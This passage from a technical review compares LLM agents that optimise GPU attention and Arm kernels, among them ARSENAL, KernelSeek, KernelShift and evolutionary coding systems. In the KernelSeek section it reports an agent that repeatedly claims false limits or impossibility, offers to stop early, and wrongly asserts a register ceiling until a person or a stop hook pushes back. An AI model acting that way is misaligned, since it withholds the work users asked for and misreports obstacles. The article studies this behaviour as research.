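The blind spot is real but explains little of ARSENAL's result. The same relative gain would have taken ARSENAL from 0.48 to only about 0.53, and a fixed delay of a few microseconds is a smaller share of a slower kernel's running time. Most of the missing speed must have been in the kernel itself, which all the tools examined.

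### A promotion rule that favoured caution

ARSENAL promoted a candidate only if its slowest configuration improved. The orchestrator would therefore have rejected a rewrite that doubled the speed of the other 25 configurations but left the slowest unchanged, even though the geometric mean would have risen from 0.48 to 0.93. It could have promoted a candidate that made the slowest configuration 4% faster and the other 25 each 10% slower, although the mean would have fallen to 0.43.

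ARSENAL's rule, like AutoKernel's, could not keep a new design that was slower at first. The logs contain no rewrite that the orchestrator rejected and that later proved fast. The closest case is the new kernel that the agent dismissed at step 112.

Of the 313 candidates, 312 were correct, which Oliaro and colleagues see as another sign of caution. They report that 30–55% of candidates are wrong in other systems that evolve CUDA kernels. The ARSENAL figure is inflated by 180 old kernels that the system measured again, but without them the model still got 132 out of 133 right. The logs list only one build per step, so the agent apparently submitted its code without compiling it first. A complete rewrite of an attention kernel would rarely work on the first build, which supports their interpretation.

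However, the agent also made at most one error in its first 35 steps, when the kernel gained all its speed, so an almost perfect record is compatible with real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 may just make fewer mistakes than the models in the older systems. An agent that debugs a rewrite before submitting it can take large risks without logging a failure. The unbroken series of local edits after step 35 is therefore better evidence of caution than the correctness rate.

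The loop's rules gave the agent reason to be cautious, because a wrong candidate could not win and each session had only one attempt. Oliaro and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which language models also search greedily, so the rules may not be the only cause of the agent's caution.

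## Experiments on how language models search

ARSENAL's logs cover a single run, so they cannot show whether a pattern comes from the model or from the loop around it. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence on this. Researchers gave models small search problems, labelled thousands of recorded edits, and moved the same kernels to newer hardware.

### Fixed weights and a growing log

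Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, compared language models with classical optimisers, which search for good settings without any knowledge of the task. Both propose a candidate, receive a score and propose again, but they store the results differently:

```
classical optimiser:  next candidate = q(state)
                      new state      = update(state, candidate, score)

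language model:       next candidate = q(weights, context)
                      new context    = context + candidate + score
```

A classical optimiser keeps an estimate of where good candidates probably lie and updates it after every result. A language model's weights stay the same throughout the run, and new results are only added to its context.

The main classical optimiser in the study was CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws candidates at random from a normal distribution, then moves the distribution's centre towards the candidates that scored best. It also adjusts the distribution's width and shape, stretching it along a promising direction and shrinking it as the search approaches a minimum.

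Redko and colleagues argue that fixed weights leave a model dependent on what it learned in training. The equations alone do not establish this, because the code of CMA-ES is fixed too and its state is only a summary of earlier trials. A language model could in principle work out that summary from the log, but only experiments can show whether models do so.

### Fifty trials on unknown functions

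Each model had 50 trials to find the lowest point of an unknown function. The model received the permitted range and the scores of the points it had already proposed, and it could reply only with the next point. The table gives averages for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Tasks | Wins, models : CMA-ES | Coverage, models | Coverage, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial functions, two variables | 82 : 18 | 35.3% | 44.8% |
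| 100 physical systems, two variables | 40 : 60 | 21.6% | 71.2% |
| 48 standard test functions, two variables | 26 : 22 | 26.2% | 37.1% |
| 48 standard test functions, five variables | 13 : 35 | 19.6% | 41.1% |

With two variables, coverage is the area of a circle drawn around all the points tried, divided by the permitted area. A single distant trial enlarges the circle, so coverage only roughly measures how widely a search ranged.

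The artificial functions have many good minima. Their score is the absolute value of a formula, so it reaches zero, the best possible score, along any curve where the formula changes sign. A search that moves downhill has a good chance of reaching such a curve from almost any starting point.

In the physical tasks, the model had to recover two hidden numbers, such as the amplitude and frequency of a pendulum, from its motion at 20 moments. Redko and colleagues attribute the models' losses to isolated solutions, which a search can find only by trying several regions. This cannot fully explain the losses, because 20 of the 100 tasks concern a spring whose equation is a straight line. Apart from a small added disturbance, the error in those tasks has a single valley that leads to the solution.

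The models also took straighter paths than CMA-ES. On the physical tasks, the straight-line distance from the first point to the last was 68% of the path's length for the models and 17% for CMA-ES.

Searching more widely was not enough to fix this. When Redko and colleagues put the models inside a tree search that forced them to explore, coverage on the physical tasks rose to 96%, but the plain models still won 54 of the 100 comparisons. In a hybrid called Centaur, the language model can override the proposals of CMA-ES, and CMA-ES learns from the results. Centaur did better than the tree search, beating the plain models on 67 of the 100 tasks.

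More trials did not help either. On the five-variable functions, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat CMA-ES on 12 of 48 tasks with 50 trials, but on only 5 with 100 trials.

How widely a model searches can vary with the task, however. DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 71% of the permitted area on the artificial functions, more than CMA-ES did, but only 14% on the physical tasks.

In a separate test, the models received ten random points on a simple bowl-shaped function and proposed five more. The next proposal always lay closer to the best point so far than to the most recent point, even when the prompt asked for Bayesian optimisation, a classical method that also explores little-known regions. This is direct evidence that models anchor on the current best. But the best point on a bowl is usually a sensible place to continue from, so the test does not show that anchoring was harmful.

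### The same habits in kernels

Redko and colleagues then tested whether models search kernel settings just as narrowly. They kept the code of a matrix multiplication kernel and a softmax kernel unchanged, and let gpt-oss-120b choose only the numbers of threads and the tile sizes. They compared it with Optuna, a standard tuning program, and gave each 50 trials per workload on 18 workloads.

Optuna found the faster setting on 14 of them. For softmax, 84% of the model's proposals for the number of threads fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% of Optuna's. An agent that drifts towards small changes therefore uses its trials on work that an ordinary program may do better and with fewer resources.

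A poorly designed kernel stays slow even with perfect tuning. In a manual sweep of tile sizes on an A100, the best size cut the time to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices from 26.9 to 16.1 milliseconds. The tuned kernel still reached only 8.5 TFLOPS, less than half the peak of the GPU's general-purpose units and under 3% of the 16-bit peak of its tensor cores.

When models wrote whole kernels, they reused the same few settings for inputs of very different sizes. Telling them to optimise for the given size made no difference. Their usual choice of 256 threads made softmax 1.76 times slower than necessary on a large input, but only 1% slower on the smallest one.

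Another experiment compared CUDA with TVM IR, the notation the machine-learning compiler TVM uses to represent programs. Redko and colleagues argue that models know TVM IR less well, citing its rarity in public code and the models' lower certainty about each token when writing it. An agent had up to five rounds of feedback on each KernelBench task. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of correct CUDA kernels on Level 2 rose from 44% to 60% between the first round and the fifth, while the share of correct TVM IR kernels fell from 34% to 25%. Qwen3-Coder-Next and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern.

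Redko and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differed in more than the language. The TVM agent had to speed up a program that was already correct, so each rewrite could break it. The CUDA agent had to translate PyTorch code and could repair its early mistakes. With a harness that keeps the best version, the later rounds would have wasted time but not made the final result worse.

A model's familiarity with a programming language did not guarantee that its kernels would be fast. On reduced input sizes, about half of the first-round TVM IR kernels were both correct and faster than PyTorch's compiler, but almost none of the CUDA kernels were.

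TVM's own search program, MetaSchedule, changes a kernel's loops at random, uses a learned model to predict which variants will be fast, runs the most promising ones and updates the model. At KernelBench's usual sizes, MetaSchedule and the TVM agents performed roughly equally well. At the reduced sizes, such as a matrix multiplication with each dimension 16 times smaller, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65–71% of cases.

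Redko and colleagues suggest that the models' habits work well for common sizes but lead to poor choices for others. The test of thread and tile settings gives this limited support, because the usual settings reduced performance by only 1–3% on its smallest inputs and by far more on its largest. Part of MetaSchedule's lead may also come from testing more variants, since it ran with its default settings while the agents had at most five rounds.

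### Nine kinds of edit

The function tests allowed only changes to numbers, whereas *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could rewrite whole programs. It covered 121 runs, with 10,672 different programs, from four systems that keep earlier programs and ask a language model to improve them. Of the 16 tasks, six were mathematical, such as packing circles into a space, ten came from programming contests, and none involved GPU kernels.

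A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and one edit could belong to several:

| Type | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Numbers or settings only |
| Local refinement | Details within an existing routine |
| Architectural change | A different approach replaces a core part |
| Composition | A new component joins the existing ones |
| Efficiency | The same result at lower cost |
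| Bug fix | A hidden fault disappears |
| Pruning | A part of the program disappears |
| Refactor | The code's arrangement, with the same behaviour |
| External dependency | An outside library comes in or goes out |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most frequent type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues report odds ratios of 1.55 for architectural changes, 1.61 for efficiency edits and 3.58 for external dependencies. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if ordinary edits succeeded 20% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.55 would mean a success rate of about 28%.

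The 3.58 figure is the least reliable. It comes from only 104 edits, and external dependency was the only type on which the language model and a human checker did not agree well.

Tuning was still useful, even though these results look like drift. It was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits. An odds ratio also gives small and large gains equal weight, so it does not show which type of edit contributed most in total.

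The agents did waste effort restoring code they had deleted. According to the paper's main text, about 30% of the lines they added were byte-for-byte copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. In one run, an agent changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few steps later, then deleted and restored it again.

The 30% may overstate the rate of exact copies, because the paper's appendix describes it as a total that also includes lines with different numbers, comments or spacing. The rate rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, but some increase is natural because there are more and more deleted lines for a new line to match.

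The edit format may also matter. On one contest problem, lines that differed from earlier ones only in their numbers made up 20% of the changed code when DeepSeek's reasoning model submitted diffs, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time. Part of the difference could arise because a full rewrite changes more lines, so the same amount of tuning is a smaller share of the changes. But if the format does affect what the model tries, AutoKernel's preference for small diffs also encourages small ideas.

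### How much of the gain was tuning

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of a run's progress a tuning program could have supplied. They treated a program as a structure *s* with adjustable numbers θ and defined

```
tuning ceiling of s = best score of s(θ) over all θ
tuning gap          = final best score of the run − tuning ceiling of s
```

A large positive gap means the agent must have found a better structure after *s*. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning the earlier program would have done at least as well as the rest of the run.

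They estimated the ceiling with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model that predicts a score, with an uncertainty, for every untested setting. It can choose a setting for its good prediction or its large uncertainty. For each program taken from the middle of a run, a language model chose up to eight numbers worth tuning, and the optimiser tried eight random settings, then 16 that it selected.

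These 24 tuning trials improved 22 of 36 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues compared tuning with the agent's final best score in 15 cases, and tuning matched or beat that score in 13. On one geometry problem, the agent reached 0.521 in 100 steps, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

The later part of those runs therefore achieved little that plain tuning could not have. But the result also shows that the agents had missed good numbers for structures they already had. On these tasks, an agent could have left the numbers to a tuning program and used its own trials to explore new structures.

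### Unfamiliar instructions

In *KERNELSHIFT*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 99 real kernels for Arm processors and tested newer models on it. Arm's instructions have changed over several generations. Neon instructions process a fixed number of values at once, while SVE and SVE2 process vectors of varying length. SME2 adds matrix tiles, small two-dimensional storage areas where the processor accumulates products, so a fast matrix multiplication needs a different design.

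The agents started from simple C++ loops and could compile, test or inspect a kernel up to 40 times. They did well with established instructions. The best system wrote SVE kernels that ran on average 2.74 times as fast as those in ncnn, a widely used library for running neural networks, and 1.95 times as fast as those in llama.cpp. The best average speed against KleidiAI, a library that Arm tuned by hand, was 0.70 times that of the library's kernels.

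Many of the large speedups came from weak baselines. The llama.cpp code for RMSNorm was only 1.3 times as fast as plain loops, and the agents typically beat it by a factor of six. Where the expert code was 25 to 29 times as fast as plain loops, the agents reached only 57% to 69% of its speed.

The next table shows how five models fared when six KleidiAI kernels moved from SVE to SME2. Speeds are relative to Arm's own kernel for each generation.

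| Model | SVE | SME2 | Final SME2 kernels with matrix tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 5 of 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 5 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.18 | 0.07 | – |

On one 16-bit matrix multiplication, Opus used the tiles and reached 0.94 times the speed of Arm's kernel. Sonnet and DeepSeek kept to vector-style code and reached 0.06 and 0.05 times its speed. Moving from SVE to SVE2, which adds instructions without requiring a new design, changed the relative speed by at most 6% for any model tested.

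One agent did worse when it had more types of instruction to choose from. On an Apple M4, GPT-5.6-luna reached 0.141 times the expert speed when it could use only Neon. This fell to 0.059 when Huang and colleagues also allowed the version of SVE that comes with SME2, and rose to 0.085 when they added SME2's tiles. The agent tried the new vector instructions, but often failed to get them working and sometimes fell back to plain C. It wrote code for the tiles only twice in all its SME2 runs, and neither version passed the tests.

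Arm's documentation raised this agent's SME2 score from 0.083 to 0.130, but mostly because the agent went back to Neon. With the documentation, 14 of its 20 best kernels used Neon, compared with 7 without it. A list of common SME2 mistakes raised the score to 0.167 but made 5 of the 20 kernels slower. Reading about the hardware therefore helped the agent avoid errors but did not teach it the new design. This is consistent with the results for ARSENAL, which did not visibly benefit from its manuals.

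Sonnet's kernels were 23–25% faster after 100 calls than after 40, mainly because the agent restructured a few of them between about the 40th and the 60th call. Stopping at 40 calls, or after a handful of failures, would have prevented those changes.

### Stopping early and starting again

Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025) had already observed in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* that models give up too soon. In their system, ComPilot, a language model chooses changes to a program's loops, such as tiling them or running them in parallel. A compiler checks that each change preserves the program's result, applies it and reports the speed. The model can also declare that it has nothing more to try.

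The language model often stopped searching too early, either after one large gain or after several failures. Prompting it to continue generally produced faster programs. Merouani and colleagues interpret stopping after a large gain as caution, and stopping after repeated failures as a sign that the search is stuck in a local optimum.

They also restarted the search from scratch. On 150 test cases, one run of 30 trials gave a typical speedup of 2.66, and the best of five runs gave 3.54. Five runs use five times as many trials, so the comparison does not show that restarting beats a single run of 150 trials. But on some programs, separate runs settled at clearly different speeds, and restarting gives the model a chance to abandon a poor design.

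The model reached a speedup of 2.01 even without feedback on its proposals. Most of the gain therefore came from knowledge acquired before the first trial, which supports Redko and colleagues' emphasis on training. Feedback still helped, and the share of proposals that would have changed the program's result fell during the run.

### Small ideas in a record of human progress

People also make many small improvements, so a long list of small edits does not by itself mean that an agent searches badly. METR (2026) examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

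With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher sorted the records by how original each idea was. Shallow ideas include upgrading a library or changing a setting, and moderate ones adapt a known technique with some expertise. Deep ideas are new or come from an unexpected field, and breakthroughs are new research that others adopt widely. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave a speedup of about 21 times, and deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by the remaining factor of about 1.5.

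However, a large change to the code need not be original. One contributor gained 30% by replacing the way the program computed attention with FlexAttention, a ready-made PyTorch tool. An agent that looks for known structural changes can therefore make large gains without deep ideas.

The history also shows that people turned more to inventing ideas when easy gains ran out. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

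Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated all of them shallow or moderate. METR does not treat this as strong evidence against agents, since recent human records look similar and four cases is a very small sample. The list also leaves out failed attempts. In July, METR (2026) added that public reports of agents' contributions favour successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

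### Weighing the explanations

Four explanations of the drift towards small changes fit at least some of these results: habits from training, anchoring on the current best solution, feedback that rewards only immediate gains, and a sensible preference for easy gains.

Habits and gaps in knowledge best explain the SME2 results. The agents started from slow loops rather than a finely tuned kernel, so a working kernel with matrix tiles would have been an immediate and very large improvement. Most models still failed to write one. ARSENAL's stall needs a different explanation, because its agent named the right structural changes and then dismissed them.

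Anchoring is a better fit for that stall, and the function tests show that it can occur without a harness that keeps only immediate gains. In those tests, the models could try any point and could move to worse ones for a while, and the log kept every result. They still tended to search close to the best point so far.

Pelleriti and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. One of their four systems, GEPA, rejected about 80% of the programs it produced, while the other three accepted all of theirs. Agents restored deleted code at a similar rate in all four. The systems differed in other ways too, but accepting every program evidently did not stop agents from restoring deleted code.

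The acceptance rule can still make the drift towards small changes worse, because a greedy harness deletes designs that start out slower. None of these studies ran the same model on the same kernel with two different acceptance rules, so they cannot show how large this effect is.

Taking easy gains first is often right, and it explains much of the tuning at the start of a run, but not why agents keep tuning after the gains stop. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, structural edits were more likely to succeed, so a preference for tuning would make sense only if tuning brought larger gains or used fewer resources. The late restructuring in KernelShift suggests that some agents do switch to structural edits if the budget allows it.

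The most likely explanation for the drift towards small changes is that a model starts with familiar edits because they often work, then stays near its best version, while a greedy harness discards the alternatives. How much each cause matters probably varies with the kernel and the model.

### From these models to current agents

The function tests probably understate what a current coding agent can do. Redko and colleagues' models could only reply with the next point, whereas an agent that runs programs could run Optuna. Such an agent can therefore easily fix poor tuning with a tool, though choosing a new structure is harder to delegate.

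Pelleriti and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two DeepSeek models, while most of Merouani and colleagues' results come from the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. KernelShift gives the best evidence on recent agents, and the models it tested differed widely. Opus 4.8 used the matrix tiles in most of its final kernels, so not all language models fail to adopt them. KernelShift tested its newest model, Claude Fable 5.1, only in a separate experiment with established instructions.

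Results from the company Prime Intellect also show how quickly agents' results can change. They come from a variant of the NanoGPT contest in which agents may change the training method but not the kernels, and the score is the number of training steps. In May 2026, the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. Opus and a second agent had made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks.

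A later comparison of 18 models, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, lists a human record of 2,600 steps, against a baseline of 3,290. Claude Fable 5 came closest to the record with 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. GPT-5.5 closed only 8%, but its run lasted 1.1 days and Fable's lasted 8.7, so the difference reflects the length of the runs as well as the models.

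## The same task with a person asking questions, and a contest that compared both ways of working

After ARSENAL stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, Oliaro and colleagues kept ARSENAL's test program but removed its menu of optimisations, prepared reading and store of lessons. In KernelSeek, an ordinary coding agent works in long sessions, and a person steers it with short messages, many of them questions.

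### A stop condition that the harness computes

KernelSeek's harness is a single command that builds, checks and times each candidate, with the seed as the baseline.

The goal is a condition on these measurements, for example:

```
for every scenario s:
    output(s) is correct   and   seed_time(s) / candidate_time(s) ≥ 1
```

Whenever the agent tries to end its turn, a script called a stop hook checks the condition and, if any part of it fails, sends the agent back to work with a list of the failures. In the sessions with records of such events, the agent claimed 126 times that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible, and the hook returned it to work 59 times. The agent also asked the person 35 formal questions, and in 24 of them it offered to stop or to accept the current result.

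Oliaro and colleagues recommend setting a condition for every scenario, because an agent can meet a target for the average by improving the cases it already handles well. For example, if nine scenarios run at 1.1 times the baseline's speed and one runs at 0.43 times, the geometric mean is still just above 1.

They also advise against letting a language model decide whether the agent has met the goal. When they tried this, the model accepted the result even though two 8-bit scenarios ran at only 0.20 and 0.34 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. The person objected, and the agent raised those figures to 0.66 and 0.77.

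A computed condition prevents an agent from stopping too early, but it does not show whether the goal can be reached. The finished Hopper kernel is still slower than FlashAttention-3 in 47 of 182 scenarios, so a person also has to decide when further work is no longer worthwhile.

### What the person wrote

The 16 archived sessions, from June to August 2026, contain 162 messages from the person and about 11,500 tool calls by the agent, or about 71 per message. Only 44 of the messages were mainly questions. Another 58 were instructions, 30 were approvals, 19 were corrections and 11 set goals.

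The person asked questions at the start of a campaign, when progress stalled, when the agent claimed to have reached a limit or finished, after a suspiciously large gain, and when the agent explained away a wrong result. The most common questions were about whether a measurement was sound, such as whether an improvement was just noise. The next most common were about how a claimed limit compared with an independent estimate of what was possible.

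According to Oliaro and colleagues, a good question requires the agent to make a measurement it can already make, without giving it the answer. For example, if the person asks whether time is being lost inside the kernel or outside it, the agent has to profile both.

### The result on the shared configurations

| | ARSENAL | KernelSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed relative to FlashAttention-3 | 0.48 | 1.13 |
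| Slowest configuration | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Configurations at parity or better | 0 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Active hours until the best result | 44.7 | 41.3 |
| Messages from a person | none | 40, including 17 questions |

KernelSeek started at 0.009 times the speed of FlashAttention-3, because its kernel still handled many of these configurations with slow general code. It reached 0.96 times after 21 hours, 1.02 after 66 and 1.13 after 68. The project was idle for 26.7 of those 68 hours.

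Oliaro and colleagues treat KernelSeek's 40 turns, against ARSENAL's 133 steps, as a sign of efficiency, but a turn and a step are different units. An ARSENAL step allowed one candidate, whereas KernelSeek could build and test many in a turn. At KernelSeek's average rate across all sessions, 40 turns would include about 93 builds and 231 benchmark runs, compared with 133 of each for ARSENAL. How much computation KernelSeek's language model used is unknown, so the comparison does not show that KernelSeek needed less computation overall.

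### Three questions that changed the agent's course

The first turning point came when the mean speed was 0.44 times that of FlashAttention-3. The agent was prioritising the code for queries and keys of length 128. The person asked which configurations were bringing down the mean. A table of all the configurations showed that those with lengths 96, 192 and 256 still ran on the slow fallback, at a speed of about 0.01. Four hours later the agent had moved them off the fallback, and the mean was 0.96.

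A few very slow cases can dominate a geometric mean. If five of 26 configurations run at 0.01 and the others at parity, the mean is

```
(0.01⁵ × 1²¹)^(1/26) = 0.41
```

Making the other 21 configurations 10% faster would raise this only to 0.45.

This question would probably not have helped ARSENAL, which profiled its slowest configuration at every step and promoted only candidates that improved it. The gain shows that KernelSeek's agent had the wrong priority but does not explain why ARSENAL stalled.

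Later, when the mean was 1.02, the agent called the remaining gap a "genuine ceiling within the harness rules". The person pointed out that FlashAttention-3 had to follow the same rules and asked why it could be faster. The agent then profiled the CPU side of the call and found that the delay of 2 to 5 microseconds mentioned earlier came from filling an array with initial values before each launch. Removing this step raised the mean to 1.13. The configurations that divide one long list of keys among several blocks improved from 0.87 to 0.97.

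A delay this small matters only for short kernels. Saving 4 microseconds makes a 40-microsecond call 11% faster, but a one-millisecond call only 0.4% faster. For this change, the agent had to look outside the kernel, at a part of the system it could have profiled at any time, but it didn't need a new idea about attention.

The third question concerned queries and keys of length 256, where the kernel ran at 0.84 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. The agent claimed that the number of registers ruled out a faster kernel, and the language model acting as judge had accepted this twice. The claim rested on a real constraint. A group of 128 threads accumulates 64 output rows of 256 numbers, which takes 64 × 256 / 128 = 128 registers per thread and leaves room for only one block per multiprocessor.

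The person asked whether this was really a register floor. The profile showed that the tensor cores were busy only 44% of the time, because the threads that fed them were waiting for keys and values. Three smaller changes failed: halving the tile height, dividing the registers differently, and splitting the vectors. Reorganising the whole kernel then raised the speed to 0.95–0.96, and the agent noted that its conclusion about the floor had been wrong.

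The final measurement was 0.94, and Oliaro and colleagues still attribute the remaining gap partly to registers. So the agent had found a real obstacle but greatly overestimated its effect. Nobody questioned a very similar claim about registers in ARSENAL's memory.

The kernel was correct in all 40 scenarios, but the person also asked whether these covered the ways real programs call it. The agent then adopted the full test grid and found that the kernel's results were wrong in 6 of 58 cases, some by factors of more than 100.

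### The finished kernels

The full campaigns produced one attention kernel for Hopper GPUs and one for Blackwell GPUs. Each is a single file that uses none of NVIDIA's kernel libraries. Both gave correct results in every scenario they could run. However, neither covers the backward pass, and the Blackwell kernel does not yet accept 8-bit inputs.

The table gives geometric mean speedups. The fastest alternative is whichever of FlashAttention, FlashInfer (an open-source library for running language models) and NVIDIA's closed-source library cuDNN was quickest in each scenario.

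| Test set | Hopper: over FlashAttention-3 | Over fastest alternative | Blackwell: over FlashAttention-4 | Over fastest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention's test grids | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.09 |
| Masks and boundary cases, mostly short | 1.55 | 1.31 | 2.02 | 1.42 |
| Sweeps over lengths and model types | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Production shapes | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
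| All | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1.07 |

The 1.46 speedup depends heavily on the choice of baseline. cuDNN was the fastest alternative in 92 of the 124 Blackwell scenarios. FlashAttention-4 is also unusually slow in six scenarios that store keys and values as 8-bit numbers, where KernelSeek's kernel is 4.5 to 9.9 times as fast. Without those six, the mean speedup over FlashAttention-4 falls to 1.37.

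The boundary cases raise the averages too. Their kernels run so briefly that most of the measured gain on Blackwell comes from FlashAttention-4's slow launch code, and the kernels themselves run at about the same speed. Without that test set, the mean speedups over the fastest alternative are about 1.06 on Hopper and 0.98 on Blackwell. The Blackwell kernel is about as fast as the best existing ones, which is still a very good result for a file written without libraries.

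One fast path also benefits from the way the harness arranges memory. Programs that serve language models store keys and values in pages that can be scattered across memory, but the harness places the pages in order. Switching off the fast path reduced the speed in two long-text scenarios from 1.01 and 0.90 times that of FlashAttention-4 to 0.77 and 0.78 times.

### An evolutionary search that missed a delay outside the kernel

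Oliaro and colleagues also put the agent inside an evolutionary search modelled on NVIDIA's AVO. In each of four generations, the agent made six different changes to separate copies of a Blackwell kernel. A second agent reviewed the results and wrote the next directions as questions.

The first generation raised the speed from 0.29 to 0.68 times that of FlashAttention-4. The main question in that generation was whether it would help to use persistent scheduling, with the longest tiles first and successive tiles overlapping. The next three generations added only 0.10 in total, and the search stalled at 0.78. By then the kernel itself took fewer clock cycles than FlashAttention-4.

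Somebody then asked where the time was going. The agent profiled the whole call and found that the program copied data from the GPU to the CPU before each launch and waited for the copy to finish, which took about 38 microseconds. Removing the copy brought the kernel's speed level with FlashAttention-4's. The figures are consistent, because a 173-microsecond call running at 0.78 times the baseline's speed would match the baseline if it were 38 microseconds shorter.

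The search had missed this because all its directions concerned the kernel. Those directions were also phrased as questions, so the phrasing alone was evidently not enough. The first one even named the techniques to try, which conflicts with the rule that a good question contains no answer. The evidence for the last question is weaker than for the three turning points, because the episode appears in the project's history but not in the archived sessions.

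### Objections and replies

Oliaro and colleagues acknowledge that each system had only one run. KernelSeek also had a head start, because its agent had built a kernel for a different set of 40 scenarios in the two days before the comparison. Oliaro and colleagues argue only that the gap exists and is large, and they rely on the turning points to explain it.

The two systems also ran in different coding tools, ARSENAL in Claude Code and KernelSeek, for at least part of its comparison run, in Cursor. The Cursor sessions had no stop hook, so the computed stop condition may have contributed little to the 1.13. The records of those sessions also do not show which language model was running.

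A more serious problem is that the systems differed in much more than whether a person asked questions. KernelSeek's agent could refer back to its earlier work within a session, test many versions before choosing one, and start other agents to explore ideas. ARSENAL had one attempt per session and a rule that rejected new designs that were slower at first. Giving ARSENAL's model the same freedom without any questions might have closed much of the gap, but no such run exists.

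Oliaro and colleagues also address the objection that an expert did the real work. They say that the person wrote no kernel code and that none of the 63 messages phrased as questions prescribed a CUDA technique, but they concede that the person used expertise in computer systems to decide which measurement to demand and when. Those 63 messages also exclude most of the 58 instructions, the largest group of messages.

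The person could also point to a faster kernel, FlashAttention-3. It ran on the same chip under the same rules, so its speed proved that a claimed limit was false. Where no faster kernel exists, Oliaro and colleagues suggest using a roofline. This is weaker evidence because even the best attention kernels stay well below the roofline, so an agent could still argue that the rest of the gap is unavoidable. Oliaro and colleagues have not yet run a campaign without a faster kernel for comparison.

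To make the method reusable, they compiled a bank of 101 questions that an agent can ask itself. The first version was too specific to the attention kernels, with 21 of its 48 questions naming the existing kernel as the comparison. The released version is more general, but 72 of its questions come only from public accounts of kernel engineering and have never been used to steer an agent.

Nobody has tested whether the question bank can replace the person. Oliaro and colleagues propose an experiment with the same model and budget in four conditions: ARSENAL's loop, the agent with only the harness, the agent with questions from the bank, and the agent with a person. The harness-only condition would also show how much the questions add beyond the effect of giving the agent freedom.

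### The FlashInfer contest

The FlashInfer AI Kernel Generation Contest, held for the MLSys 2026 conference, had separate categories for autonomous and assisted agents. *Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of the entries, says that a Full-Agent submission had to reproduce the kernel from start to finish, while the Agent-Assisted category allowed people and agents to work together. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that teams had 13 weeks to optimise five kernels for the B200.

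The kernels covered three parts of recent language models:

- A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer sends each token to 8 of many small networks. The kernel has to sort tokens by network, multiply matrices of 8-bit numbers and put the results back in order.
- DeepSeek's sparse attention (DSA) needs two kernels. An indexer scores the earlier tokens and selects the best 2,048, and the attention kernel then reads only those.
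- Gated DeltaNet (GDN) replaces the growing list of keys and values with a matrix *S* of fixed size. One kernel processes a prompt (prefill) and the other generates new tokens (decode).

For each token, GDN updates its matrix and computes an output:

```
S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ
o_t = S_t q_t
```

The factor α makes old information fade. The bracket removes what the matrix had stored under the key *k*, and the last term of the first line stores the new value *v*. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a simple prefill kernel processes the prompt one token at a time. A faster design processes the prompt in chunks and does most of the computation as matrix multiplications.

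### Expert directions against an autonomous search

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma et al., 2026) compared assisted and autonomous work on all five kernels. In the assisted version, Codex and Claude Code wrote candidates. The harness tested each one on a few representative inputs, profiled it if it passed, and ran the best on all the inputs. To become the new leader, a candidate had to improve the average without introducing errors, and people had to approve it.

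When progress stalled, a person could switch between GPT and Claude models, ask other agents for a review, supply reference kernels or change the programming language. People had also written the agents' instructions and collected reference code from several libraries. The autonomous version used LoongFlow, an evolutionary system that plans, runs and summarises its own experiments.

| Kernel | Assisted (µs) | Autonomous (µs) | FlashInfer baseline (µs) | Autonomous time / assisted time |
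|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN prefill | 52.0 | 688.9 | 712.2 | 13.25 |
| MoE | 286.3 | 1,742.6 | 463.9 | 6.09 |
| DSA indexer | 6.9 | 32.7 | 124.4 | 4.74 |
| DSA attention | 11.2 | 22.8 | 331.7 | 2.04 |
| GDN decode | 6.2 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 1.35 |

The assisted kernels were faster than the autonomous ones in all five cases, and two of the autonomous kernels were slower than the baseline. The largest difference came from making the chunked design the default, a structural change that cut the assisted GDN prefill kernel's time from 185 to 52 microseconds.

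The experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from the person's directions, because the autonomous system evaluated only 10 iterations for each GDN kernel and 20 to 40 for the others. On four of the five kernels, the fastest version came from the last iteration or the one before it, so more iterations might have produced faster kernels.

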